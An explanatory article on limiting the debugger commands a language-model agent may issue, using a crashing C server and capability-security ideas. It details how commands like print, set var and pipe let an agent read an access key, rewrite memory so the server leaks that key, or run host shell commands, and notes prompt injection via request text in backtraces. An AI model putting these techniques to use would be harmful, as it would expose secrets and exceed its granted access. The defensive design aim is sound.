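# Least-privilege command sets for language-model agents that use debuggers

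## What a debugger is and how a language model drives one

A debugger is a program for looking inside another program while it runs, or for finding out what that program was doing when it crashed. The first interactive debugger, DDT, offered breakpoints, single-stepping and stack navigation in 1961, according to *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024). Widely used debuggers now include GDB and LLDB, for compiled languages such as C, C++ and Rust, and pdb, for Python. A person normally types the commands, but language models can now type them too. Since a debugger gives its user close to full control over another program, someone has to decide how much of that control the model should get.

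The *target* is the program being debugged. The *host* is the machine and user account on which the debugger runs. Target and host are often on the same computer, but a command can harm one without harming the other.

Ubuntu's copy of the GDB manual page lists four things GDB can do: start the target, make it stop on chosen conditions, examine what has happened once it has stopped, and change things in it. Changing the target is an ordinary, advertised use that lets the programmer try out a correction for one bug and go on to look for another.

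### Debugging a small server

The running example is an invented server written in C. When it starts, it reads an access key from a file. The key gives access to the storage service that holds the server's user records, so the server keeps the key in memory while it runs. For each request, it looks up a user and sends back a greeting.

```c
void greet(int client, struct user *u) {
    dprintf(client, "Hello, %s\n", u->name);    // line 12
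}

void handle(int client, struct config *cfg, char *id) {
    struct user *u = find_user(cfg, id);        // null if no such user
    greet(client, u);                           // line 17
}

int main(void) {
    struct config cfg;
    load_config(&cfg);                          // cfg.key holds the access key
    ...
    handle(client, &cfg, id);                   // line 31
}
```

The bug is that `greet` doesn't check whether `find_user` returned a null pointer, a value that refers to nothing. `find_user` returns one when it finds no record, and `greet` then tries to read a name through it. The hardware detects an attempt to read memory the program isn't allowed to access, and the operating system ends the program with a segmentation fault.

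A programmer can bring GDB to this server in several ways: start the server under GDB, attach GDB to a server process that is already running, or open a core dump, which is a file holding the memory of a process as it was when it crashed. Suppose the programmer starts it under GDB with `run` and sends a request for a user called zoe, who has no record. The server crashes, GDB takes over, and the command `backtrace` (`bt` for short) prints something like this:

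```
#0  greet (client=7, u=0x0) at server.c:12
#1  0x8048a5b in handle (client=7, cfg=0xbffff8d0, id=0x804c1a0 "zoe") at server.c:17
#2  0x8048b92 in main () at server.c:31
```

This is the call stack. According to GNU's GDB manual, each function call creates a block of data called a stack frame, which holds the place the call came from, the call's arguments and the function's local variables. Frame 0 belongs to the function that was running when the target stopped, and each line below it shows the caller of the function above. The `u=0x0` in the top line is the null pointer, so an experienced programmer could already make a good guess at the cause of the crash. Real crashes can look much the same. *Finding Out Where You Are*, part of a GDB tutorial from the French research laboratory LRDE, includes one in which the library function `strcpy` received `0x0` as the destination address.

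GDB keeps one frame selected at a time and looks up variable names there. The command `up` selects the caller's frame. `print id` then shows the name from the request and, as GDB's *Selecting a Frame* documents, `list` prints ten lines of source code centred on the call. According to GNU, `print` evaluates an expression in the target's own programming language and displays the result, while a lower-level command, `x`, displays the contents of memory at a given address.

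The trace shows that `greet` received a null pointer, but not why. To find out, the programmer can run the server again with a breakpoint on `handle`. A breakpoint stops the target whenever execution reaches a chosen place. A watchpoint, in GNU's terms, is a special breakpoint that stops the target when the value of an expression changes. Once the server stops at the start of `handle`, `next` executes one source line and stops again. `step` does the same but goes inside any function the line calls. `finish` runs to the end of the selected function and prints its return value, and `continue` lets the target run on. GNU describes the usual technique as setting a breakpoint where the suspect code begins, running to it, and then stepping through the code while examining the interesting variables until the problem happens. Here, running `finish` inside `find_user` would print a null pointer, which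 would tell the programmer that `find_user` had returned it.

All of this belongs to one *debug session*, which is one run of a debugger attached to a target, together with its breakpoints, settings, selected frame and the target's stopped or running state.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot do any of this directly, because it produces only text. An ordinary program, the agent or "harness", connects the model to the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries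 the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. One user request may take hundreds of tool calls.

When the tool is a debugger, the exchange about the crash above starts with the user asking why the server keeps crashing. The model emits a tool call containing the string `bt`, the harness passes the string to GDB, GDB prints the three lines, and the harness adds them to the prompt. With `u=0x0` now in its context, the model emits `up`, then `print id`, then `list`, one call at a time, and eventually an explanation. Published tools work in much the same way. In ChatDBG, an assistant that Levin and colleagues built on top of existing debuggers, the model calls a function named `debug` with a command such as `p len(stats)` and receives the debugger's output. LLDB comes with a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of offering tools to language models.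 According to LLDB's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the server's single tool runs the same commands a user would type.

Most coding agents still work without a debugger. They edit the code, run it in a shell and read the output, adding print statements when the output doesn't show enough, as Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) observe in *Pdb or Not to Be*. A debugger gives direct access to the stack frames and values that a shell user has to reconstruct. It may also be safer, because a shell exposes the agent's entire environment, while a debugger is at least nominally a tool for examining one program. Whether its access is actually narrower depends on which of its commands the agent can use.

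The model only proposes commands and the harness runs them, so a program can inspect each command before it runs and refuse it. Telling the model in the prompt to use only `bt` and `list` is no substitute, because without such a check the harness will still run any other command the model emits.

Debugger output accumulates in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, and the harness sends all of it with every request until the conversation grows too long and the harness condenses it. Anything GDB prints therefore goes to wherever the model runs, often a company's servers, and goes there again with each later step.

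### What an agent with a debugger can damage

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* divides security violations into three categories: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. A debugger makes all three possible, though not all against the same target.

The obvious danger to the target is modification, since GDB can overwrite its memory. Denial of use is easier to overlook. The first thing GDB does after attaching to a process is stop it, according to GNU. If the agent attaches to a server that is handling live requests and then spends two minutes on a series of model calls, users get no answers for those two minutes, even if the agent issued only harmless-looking `print` commands. A `run` command is worse, because it kills the process GDB is attached to. GDB asks for confirmation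 by default, but a setting turns this off, and an agent trying to reproduce the crash could easily issue `run`. Working from a core dump avoids these dangers because there is no live process to stop or alter, but it does not protect the host or the secrets in the dump.

The debugger puts the host at risk because it runs under somebody's account and can reach that account's files and network connections. Levin and colleagues warn that a model could issue a debugging command containing arbitrary code, which might delete files. A sandbox around the agent may not help. Codex sandboxes its own shell tool, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not extend to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. How well a debugger is contained when Codex reaches it over MCP therefore depends on the people who set it up.

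A debugger can also expose secrets in the target's memory. The server needs its access key in usable form, so it keeps the key in memory as plain text, and `print cfg.key` in the right frame displays it. The command changes nothing on the target or the host, but it is harmful because the key is now in the model's context, has probably left the machine, and will be sent again with the next request.

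The key can end up in the model's input even if no attacker is involved and the agent isn't looking for it. A backtrace prints function arguments, and when an argument is a C string GDB usually prints the text, which is why "zoe" appears in the trace above. The server passes its configuration as a pointer to a structure, so only an address shows. If the programmer had passed the key to `handle` as a string, `bt` would have printed it. According to GNU's documentation, the option `-full` makes a backtrace print local variables as well, and one of the local variables in `main` is `cfg`, which contains the key. ChatDBG's first prompt includes the values of variables in each frame of the user's code, and for C programs the tool follows pointers to show what they refer to. On this server, such a prompt could well contain the key before the model had issued any commands.

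### What the diagnosis needs

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason is that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also means that fewer programs can misuse a given privilege, so fewer have to be audited when misuse is discovered.

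For the crashing server it is fairly easy to say what the job requires.

| Information or action | Needed to explain the crash? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The call stack | Yes | It places the fault in `greet`, with `handle` as the caller |
| The values of `u` and `id` | Yes | They show the null pointer and the request that produced it |
| Source lines of the functions involved | Yes | They show the missing check |
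| The access key | No | The crash has nothing to do with its value |
| Writing to the target's memory | No | The repair belongs in the source code |
| Running commands on the host | No | The evidence is all in the target and its source |

Stepping is a borderline case. With a core dump, the agent can do without stepping, and without running the target at all. If the cause of the null pointer stays unclear, it may need to run the server again and pause it partway, preferably on a test copy. The need for the access key is not entirely clear-cut either. If `find_user` had failed because the storage service rejected an expired key, the agent would need to know about the rejection, though it still wouldn't need the key's text. Least privilege is awkward to apply to debugging because it starts from what the job requires, and nobody can be sure what that is before the diagnosis is done.

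Still, the first three rows require very few commands. The Free Software Foundation's *Debugging with GDB* (2024) opens with a worked session on a faulty macro processor, on the premise that a handful of commands is enough to get started. In the session, `break`, `run`, `next` and `step` lead from the symptom to a promising function, and `backtrace` then shows where the program is in the call stack. An agent tracing a null pointer could probably do without nearly all of GDB's many other commands.

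Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, applies to how the restriction is written. They advise listing what a program may do and refusing everything else, because mistakes in that kind of list are easier to notice. If the list omits a command the agent needs, the agent gets a refusal and the mistake is soon found, whereas a dangerous command left off a list of forbidden ones still works, and perhaps nobody notices.

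The natural next step is to write a *command set*, which lists the debugger commands the agent may issue and the arguments allowed for each. But the table sorts information and actions, while a debugger accepts commands, and the same command can reveal both permitted and forbidden information. For example, `print` can display `u`, but it can also display the key. On this server, `bt` is safe but `bt -full` is not. With the frame of `handle` selected, `print cfg` shows only an address, but after one `up`, in the frame of `main`, it prints the whole structure, including the key. The question is whether the "yes" rows of that table can be turned into a command set that a program can enforce, and that lets the agent find the null pointer without obtaining the key, a way to write to the target, or a command line on the host.

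## What debugger commands can read, change and run

Debugger manuals usually group commands by task, such as setting breakpoints or examining data, but deciding what an agent may do requires knowing what each command can affect. Seven kinds of effect cover nearly all GDB, LLDB and pdb commands. Most of the GDB and LLDB examples below come from the *GDB to LLDB command map*, a list of equivalent commands from LLVM, the project that develops LLDB.

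| Effect | GDB | LLDB | pdb | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the target's state | `bt`, `info locals` | `bt`, `frame variable` | `where`, `list` | Nothing in the target, but the output may contain secrets |
| Control execution | `next`, `continue` | `next`, `continue` | `next`, `continue` | The target, and whatever its own code acts on |
| Write memory or registers | `set var x = 4` | `register write rax 123` | `!x = 4` | The target's data and what it does next |
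| Call functions in the target | `call f()` | `expr f()` | `p f()` | Whatever the function can affect |
| Run scripts or shell commands on the host | `shell`, `make` | `script` | Any Python statement | Everything the debugger's account can reach |
| Read or write files | `dump memory`, `gcore` | `process save-core` | `open()` in an expression | The host's disk |
| Attach to another process | `attach 123` | `process attach --pid 123` | The option `-p 123` when pdb starts, from Python 3.14 | A process that was not the target before |

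The pdb column differs because pdb is a Python module that normally runs in the same process as the program it debugs. It executes any line that isn't one of its own commands as Python code, which can open files and start other programs, so anyone with a pdb prompt can already do most of what the table lists. GDB runs a function call in the target's process and a shell command in a separate one, possibly under a different account. Because pdb usually involves only one process and one account, there is little distinction between harming the target and harming the host.

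Some commands have two of these effects at once. `dump memory` reads the target's memory and writes it to a file on the host. `gcore` does the same for the whole process, which on the example server includes the access key. LLVM's map also shows how to save memory as text in GDB by turning logging on, examining the memory with `x`, and then turning logging off. `x` normally only reads, but logging writes its output to a file.

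Commands that control execution can also do more than they seem to. `continue` only runs the target's own code, but in the server that code sends replies and may update user records. An agent can choose the target's arguments with `run` and change its starting environment variables with `set env`. `return` abandons the current function and can give its caller a value the agent chooses. If an agent stops the server at the start of `greet` and issues `return`, the server skips the greeting without crashing. In a function that checks a password, the same command could determine whether the check passes.

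`attach` changes which process all the other commands act on. If someone writes a command set for a test copy of a server, the same commands will also work on the live server once the agent attaches to it.

Commands that reach the host also have ordinary uses. GDB's *Shell Commands* describes `pipe`, which sends the output of a debugger command to a program on the host. For example, `pipe p var|wc` counts the words in a printed value. An agent might reasonably want to use `pipe` to shorten long output, which would otherwise fill up its prompt. Searching source code is another use. In LLVM's map, a GDB user who wants to set a breakpoint on a source line that matches a pattern first runs `shell grep` to find the line. LLDB's `breakpoint set` has an option that does the search itself, so this step needs a host shell in GDB but not in LLDB.

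### Why a command's name does not fix its effect

Some commands belong to more than one row of the table, mainly because many commands accept expressions. The agent's owner therefore can't simply allow the command names in the harmless rows and refuse the rest.

*Expression evaluation* means that the debugger computes a piece of source code using the target's variables, memory and functions. This is convenient for a person, who can type `print count * size` in the language they are already working in. In C, an assignment is also an expression. GDB's *Altering Execution* gives the example `print x=4`, which stores 4 in the target's variable `x` and then prints the expression's value, 4. A function call is an expression too, and GDB's *Calling Program Functions* confirms that `print` will make the call. The `call` command differs from `print` only by printing nothing when the function returns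 nothing.

GDB's `print` can also run shell commands on the host, because an expression can call GDB's built-in `$_shell` function. GDB itself starts the shell, so this works even when the agent is debugging a core dump. If an agent's owner allows `print` with any argument so that the agent can read variables, the agent can also write to the target, call its functions and run programs on the host.

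`set` is ambiguous in another way, because a reviewer who sees only that word can't tell whether the command will alter the target or the debugger. According to GDB's *Assignment to variables*, `set` is the same as `print` except that GDB doesn't show the value or keep it in the history. But `set` also changes the debugger's own settings, and GDB accepts abbreviated names for those. In the manual's example, the target has a variable called `g` and the programmer types `set g=4`. The variable keeps its old value, and GDB silently changes one of its own settings whose name begins with "g". Typing `set var g=4` instead avoids the problem.

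Breakpoint conditions can contain expressions too, and they accept exactly the same ones as `print`, as a contributor explained on GDB's mailing list in 2002. LLVM's map includes `break foo if strcmp(y,"hello") == 0`, which stops the target in `foo` only when `y` is the text "hello". `strcmp` is a function in the target, so GDB has to call it there to check the condition. The manual recommends some side effects, such as having a condition call a function in the target to log the program's progress.

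GDB evaluates a conditional breakpoint's condition each time the target reaches the breakpoint, so the effect also comes later than the `break` command, and may come long after it. The agent triggers the evaluation by typing `continue`, which doesn't show what the condition will do. A programmer can also attach a list of commands to a breakpoint. The GDB documentation from QNX, which makes an operating system for embedded devices, suggests using such a list to assign correct values just after a faulty line, so that the programmer can get past one bug and test for another. LLDB can run a Python script at a breakpoint, according to LLVM's *Tutorial*.

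LLDB's commands are hard to sort, even though they have a more regular form than GDB's. According to LLVM's documentation, if a user puts backticks around an argument, LLDB evaluates the text between them as an expression and passes the result to the command. The tutorial's example reads as many bytes of memory as the variable `len` specifies. An agent allowed to run `memory read` with any arguments can therefore also evaluate expressions. LLDB commands can also be spelled in more than one way. `br s` means `breakpoint set`, and users can define their own aliases, which LLDB loads from a file when it starts.

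ChatDBG checks the arguments of some commands as well as their names. GDB's permission settings work at a lower level and intercept operations no matter which command triggers them.

### What a function call does to the target

The `print` command can run code in the target by calling a function, although it may look as if it only reads data. Suppose an agent has stopped the server in `handle` and wants to know whether the lookup for zoe fails every time. It could issue `print find_user(cfg, id)`, a sensible test that needs no change to the source code.

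To call `find_user`, GDB adds a temporary frame to the target's stack, sets the registers so that execution begins at the function, and lets the target run until the function returns. GDB then restores the stack and registers, but it does not undo anything the function did. If `find_user` contacts the storage service, it sends a real request under the server's access key. If it keeps a cache of recent lookups, the cache stays changed. QNX's *Calling program functions* adds that in a program with several threads (sequences of instructions running side by side), a call may let the other threads run too. An agent that thought it had paused the server could therefore let it process part of somebody else's request.

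GDB's manual also warns that a called function may never return, and that nested calls may crash the target. By default GDB sets no time limit on a call from the prompt, but it limits calls from breakpoint conditions to 30 seconds where the target supports timeouts. If the function crashes or reaches a breakpoint, GDB normally leaves the target stopped inside it. The next `bt` includes a line reading `<function called from gdb>`, with the original stack below it. An agent might well miss that line, which a person would probably recognise, and start diagnosing a crash that its own command caused.

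Some reads that look simple require a function call. The manual's example is `p (char *) getenv ("PATH")`, which calls the standard function that looks up an environment variable. Many servers receive passwords and keys in environment variables, so an agent could obtain a secret this way without naming any of the program's own variables.

### Displaying a value can run code

LLDB separates reading from evaluation more clearly than GDB does. Its `frame variable` command prints variables from the selected frame, while `expression` runs code in the target's language. Apple's 2016 guide *Examining the Call Stack* says `frame variable` runs no code and therefore has no side effects, and calls it the safest option for a first look. LLVM's tutorial says the command is "not a full expression parser", though it supports a few operations, such as following a pointer with `->` or selecting an array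 element with `[]`.

One of the tests in LLDB's source code, which LLVM maintains, uses both `frame variable` and `expr`. The test program has an object `x` that contains a number, and a function `inc()` that adds one to it. The test displays `x` with `frame variable`, runs `expr x.inc()`, and displays `x` again. Later it does the same with `expr x.i = 10`. It checks that the debugger shows the new values, and it relies on `expr` changing the object while `frame variable` only displays it.

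The separation has exceptions. With the option `-o`, `frame variable` prints an Objective-C object's description by calling the object's own `description` method, which is code in the target. LLDB also lets users define how it displays each type of value, and according to LLVM's *Variable Formatting*, it applies these formatters to the output of both commands. Some formatters are Python scripts, which run inside LLDB on the host. Apple's account is accurate for the plain command with the usual formatters, but to rely on it, an agent's owner would have to restrict the options and control which formatters LLDB loads.

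Whether the short command `p` only reads data or also runs code depends on the version of LLDB and on the command's argument. In Apple's guide, `p` is an alias for `expression`, so it runs code. In recent versions of LLDB, it is an alias for `dwim-print` (for "do what I mean"), which LLVM's source code describes as printing "a variable or expression".

The `po` command, short for "print object", runs code by design. According to Apple, it calls code that the program's developer supplied to describe the object, such as Swift's `debugDescription`. The developer presumably wrote that code to produce a helpful line of text, but it can also do other things.

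Displaying a Python object in a debugger can run the target's own code. The `p` command in pdb calls the object's `__repr__` method, which any class can define. In Django, a web framework, displaying a query that hasn't run yet sends it to the database. If `users` holds such a query, `p users` can cause network traffic even though it contains no assignment or visible function call. The `args` command, which lists the current function's arguments, also calls `__repr__` on each of them. `where` and `list`, which mostly print source lines, are about the only pdb commands for examining the target that don't normally run its code.

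GDB has a similar feature called pretty-printers. These are scripts, usually in Python, that turn complicated data structures into readable text, and commands such as `print` and `info locals` use them automatically. They run inside GDB with the permissions of GDB's account on the host, and they can use GDB to evaluate expressions in the target. Libraries often include their own pretty-printers. By default, GDB automatically loads these scripts only from directories it is configured to trust, which is important if the agent is debugging a stranger's program.

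### Why writing memory amounts to controlling the target

Writing to memory can be as serious as running a command, because an agent that can write anywhere in a process and then let it continue can make that process do anything its permissions allow.

The simplest way to control which code runs next is to write to the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. One of them, the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction. LLVM's map of GDB commands to LLDB commands gives `register write pc` as the equivalent of GDB's `jump *$pc+8`, which skips eight bytes ahead in the program. To call a function, the debugger also writes to the program counter: it puts the arguments in place, points the program counter at the function and resumes the target. An agent denied `call` but allowed register writes and `continue` could therefore still call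 functions, though less conveniently.

Writing to memory can have the same result without any direct write to a register. Each stack frame holds the address where execution resumes when the function returns, and a debugger can overwrite that address. It can also overwrite the program's instructions. Debuggers do this routinely, because many breakpoints work by writing a trap instruction into the code to stop the processor there. Setting such a breakpoint therefore writes to the target's memory, though the debugger chooses what to write and later restores the original instruction.

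An agent can change what a program does without altering its instructions or code addresses. Suppose the server has stopped at line 17, this time for a user who does have a record, and that names and keys are both C strings. The command `set var u->name = cfg->key` changes one pointer. When the server continues, line 12 runs as written and sends "Hello, " to the client, followed by the access key. The server, rather than the debugger, sends the key over a connection it is allowed to use, so the operating system's permissions don't prevent it.

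The target's rights matter as much as the debugger's. The server can read its key file, query the storage service and reply to clients, so an agent that controls the server can do these things too. LLVM's map also includes commands for debugging a program on another machine, where the target may have access to files and networks that the agent's account lacks. If the target and the debugger run under the same account on the same machine, as they often do, the target can delete the same files that a `shell` command could, so refusing `shell` does little to protect the host from an agent that can write to the target's memory.

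The argument applies only if the target runs again after the write, which a core dump cannot do, and if the agent can choose what it writes and where. Permission to set only the variable that controls how much the server logs would give the agent much less power, because the server's code does only a few things with that variable. GDB's assignment commands, however, accept any variable or even a bare address. For example, `set {int}0x83040 = 4` stores the number 4 at that address, whatever the program keeps there.

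### Which effects the server's diagnosis needs

The diagnosis takes only reading and perhaps some control of execution, but most of the commands that do this work allow more.

| Step | GDB command | Effect needed | What else the command accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the call stack | `bt` | Read | The option `-full`, which prints local variables |
| Move to the caller | `up` | None on the target; it changes the selected frame | A number of frames to move |
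| See the requested name | `print id` | Read | Assignments, function calls and shell commands |
| See the code | `list` | Read a source file | Other places in the source |
| Stop before the lookup | `break handle` | Control execution | A condition, with everything `print` accepts |
| Reproduce the crash | `run` | Control execution | Arguments, which GDB normally passes through a shell |
| See what `find_user` returned | `finish` | Control execution and read | Nothing else of importance here |

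The agent never needs to call a function from the debugger prompt, and it needs to attach to a process only if the programmer wants to examine a server that is already running. `print` allows far more than the diagnosis needs, by a wider margin than any other command, but it is easy to replace here. GDB's `info args` lists the arguments of `handle`, including `id`, without taking an expression. In LLDB, `frame variable id` shows the value of `id`.

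Either replacement removes the assignments, function calls and shell commands that `print` allows, but the agent can still read the access key. `frame variable` can follow pointers, so in the frame of `handle` it can print `cfg->key` as well as `id`. GDB's `info locals` shows the key in the frame of `main`, as does `bt -full`.

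## Capability-based access control and what it implies for debugger commands

A rule such as "the agent may use `frame variable`" permits an operation without limiting what the agent may use it on, so the agent can still read the access key. Since the 1960s, operating-system researchers have worked on a way of granting rights that specifies the operation and the object together. Its central idea is the *capability*, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University defines as an unforgeable token that refers to an object and carries a set of access rights to it.

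### One reference for the object and the right

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 textbook on capability systems. They described a hypothetical supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that many people used at once. Each process had a list of capabilities, or C-list. An entry might refer to a segment (a block of memory) and specify whether the process could read, write or execute it. The process referred to a segment by its entry's position in the list, so it couldn't address a segment that wasn't listed.

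Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind as one use of capabilities. A process could create an "inferior sphere", a subordinate environment whose C-list started out empty. It could then copy chosen capabilities into that list and run an untested program in the sphere. A faulty program could damage only what those capabilities let it reach. The process that created the sphere could also stop the program and examine or change its state, much as GDB can.

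This arrangement protects the programmer from the program under test. It assumes that the debugger's operator is trustworthy, which a language model may not be. The debugger in the 1966 design gained little by controlling its target, because it could only give the target capabilities from its own list. On the example server, the agent may gain a great deal, because the server has rights that the agent's account may lack.

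### How capabilities differ from access lists

Most operating systems instead store rights with each resource. Each file has an access control list of the accounts that may read or write it. One table can represent both access control lists and C-lists, with a row for each subject (whoever is acting) and a column for each resource. An access control list is a column of the table and a C-list is a row, but sharing a table does not make the two equivalent.

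In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject that conclusion because the table leaves out how programs name things and how rights change. Under an access list, a program names a file with a string, and the system separately checks whether the program's account may open it. Under a capability system, the reference to the file is also the right to use it, so a program can't name something it has no right to use.

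They use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for the right people. A Unix program that opens a file presents no credentials with the request, which succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. GDB's `shell` command works the same way. The agent never has to show that anyone gave it access to a particular file, because the operating system checks only the account GDB runs under.

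In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave a small programming language two sets of rules. The access-control rules check each write when it happens, while the capability rules stop code from obtaining a write reference that it isn't authorised to use. They proved that the access-control rules are strictly more permissive. For instance, those rules let code store a reference to a forbidden location as long as the code never writes through it, whereas the capability rules block the program at that point. Both sets of rules prevent every unauthorised write, so the practical argument for capabilities is usually about writes that the system did authorise.

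### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it the right to write to files in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write to SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

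Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in SYSX, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. A program that someone manipulates into misusing its authority this way is a *confused deputy*.

Checking the file name would have been a poor repair. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Checking only for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare instead added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

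Capabilities remove the need for any of these checks. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass it a second reference for the debugging output. A user with no reference to the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

When an agent issues `dump memory` with a file name, GDB is in much the same position as the compiler. GDB opens the file under the programmer's account. If the agent supplies the name of the server's key file by mistake, and the programmer has write permission for it, GDB will overwrite the key.

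Capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. Rajani and colleagues gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, and proved that capability rules don't guarantee that a program meets it. The rules stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the object to misuse. Other attacks use implicit designation, where the attacker influences what the deputy does with references it legitimately holds. The researchers found restrictions on programs that would prevent these attacks too, but judged that such restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

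An agent is exposed to this second kind of attack. Whoever sends the server a request chooses the text of `id`, and `bt` copies that text into the model's context. If the text reads like an instruction and the model follows it, the sender has influenced which commands the agent issues, even though the agent was permitted to issue all of them. Tighter grants would limit the damage but not prevent the manipulation.

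### Permission and authority

An agent can have the ability to bring about much more than it is permitted to do directly. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, call what it may do directly *permission* and what it can bring about *authority*. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does and sends him copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it. Karp gave an example closer to the server in a discussion on a capabilities mailing list (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). Someone who may call a service has permission to call it, and if the service updates a database in response, the caller also has the authority to make that update. An agent that calls `find_user` from GDB's prompt likewise has whatever authority the storage service gives the server for lookups.

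How much authority a program needs depends on how its user names things. Miller and Shapiro show this with two Unix commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

`cp` receives two strings and has to find the files itself. Since the user might type any file names, the least authority `cp` can work with is the user's full authority to read and write files. In the second command, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for open files. `cat` needs only the right to read from one and write to the other. Unix still runs both programs with all of the user's rights, although `cat` doesn't need them for this job.

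Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege doesn't specify whether "privilege" means permission or authority, and Miller and Shapiro see an enormous difference between the two. Authority determines the possible damage but is harder to work out. From permissions alone, an analyst can calculate only an upper limit on authority, which assumes that every program involved will behave as harmfully as it can. A tighter limit requires knowing how those programs actually behave. For example, somebody has to read the server's code to work out what authority `continue` gives an agent.

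### Attenuation, revocation and confinement

In the systems that Miller and Shapiro describe, a capability gives full and permanent access to its object. To grant a weaker right, a holder passes on a reference to an intermediary object instead, which is called *attenuation*. For example, a read-only view of a file is an object that answers queries about the file and ignores requests to change it.

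Revocation uses the same approach, in a pattern that David Redell described in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use an object called Carol for a while. She creates a forwarder, which passes messages to Carol, and a revoker, which can cut the connection. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the revoker. When Alice uses the revoker, Bob's forwarder stops working, and so does every copy he has given to others.

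Revoking an agent's access doesn't take back information it has already read. If an agent has already printed the server's key, cutting its connection to GDB leaves the key in the model's context and wherever the harness has sent it.

*Confinement* is the problem of preventing a program from leaking what its user gives it. Miller and Shapiro compare the solution to a pocket calculator bought from an untrusted manufacturer. The buyer can safely enter financial data because no wires come out of the box. In software, a loader starts the untrusted code with a customer-supplied map from names to references, and the code can reach only what the map contains. Their account covers only ordinary communication, not covert channels such as signals hidden in a program's timing.

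Some researchers long believed that capability systems could not achieve confinement, largely because of an argument that Earl Boebert published in 1984. In his example, a program with low security clearance writes one of its capabilities into memory that a program with high clearance can read. The second program reads the capability and uses it to pass secrets to the lower level. Miller, Yee and Shapiro reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data, and that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

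The example server does not separate access rights from ordinary data. Its access key is a string in memory, and the storage service accepts it from anyone who presents it. An agent that reads the key therefore acquires the rights it grants and can pass them on in ordinary text. If the key permits changes to the user records, read-only access to memory can give the agent authority to change them.

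### Five implications for debugger commands

These texts don't discuss language models, and most mention debugging only in passing. The implications below come from applying their definitions directly to a debugger, not from experiments.

A grant should name both an object and an operation, because a capability, as Dennis and Van Horn defined it, does both. "Read `u` and `id` in this call of `handle`" is such a grant, whereas "use `frame variable`" covers every variable the command can reach. Miller, Yee and Shapiro make the same criticism of POSIX capabilities, which despite their name are a fixed set of permission flags that aren't tied to particular objects. One of them, `CAP_CHOWN`, lets a process change the ownership of any file on the system. They argue that least privilege requires a way to state rights to individual objects, including ones that appear and disappear while the system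 runs. A list of debugger commands alone cannot express such rights. Variables are also harder to identify than files, because `id` refers to whatever has that name in the selected frame, and the selection is part of the session's shared state.

Anyone checking a command therefore has to judge it together with its arguments, which designate the object. The programmer can allow `bt` and still refuse `bt -full`. A rule that refuses any argument containing the word `key` resembles a check for the billing file in the confused compiler, and it would miss a field called `token` that a colleague adds to the configuration later. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults apply to arguments as well as command names, so the rule should accept `u` and `id` in the frame of `handle` and refuse everything else.

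Letting an agent evaluate free-form expressions effectively grants it the target's whole authority. `print id` passes GDB a name as a string, just as a `cp` command passes file names, and GDB looks that name up among everything the target contains. Miller and Shapiro's loader instead gives code only the references on a short list. GDB gives an expression the target's variables and functions, which on the live server lead to the key file, the storage service and the clients' connections.

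Hiding some of the names wouldn't turn GDB into such a loader, because GDB also accepts bare addresses. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program must have no way to make a reference out of a number. They exclude C++ because it lets programs convert integers into pointers, and C does too. On a core dump, an expression can't call the server's functions, so the grant shrinks to reading everything in the dump. But `$_shell` can still run shell commands with the permissions of the debugger's account.

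Commands that act on the host therefore need a separate grant from commands that inspect the target. Like Hardy's compiler, GDB has authority from two sources, its control over the server and the account it runs under. A backtrace needs only the first. If the agent uses `pipe` to shorten the backtrace, it also uses the ambient authority of the programmer's account. An owner who approves `pipe` to make output easier to read has therefore approved running programs on the host. This separation is hardly possible in pdb, which usually shares the target's process and account.

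The owner has to judge a command set by what its commands can do together, because authority depends on how permissions combine. A memory write and `continue` can together send the key to a client, although neither would do so alone. The table applies the distinction between permission and authority to several grants on the live server.

| What the agent may issue in GDB | Permission | Authority |
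|---|---|---|
| `info args`, in the frame of `handle` | Read three arguments | Learn the name in the request |
| `info locals`, in any frame | Read the local variables | Learn the key, and with it whatever the storage service grants to a holder of the key |
| `continue` | Resume the server | Cause whatever the server does next, such as replying to clients |
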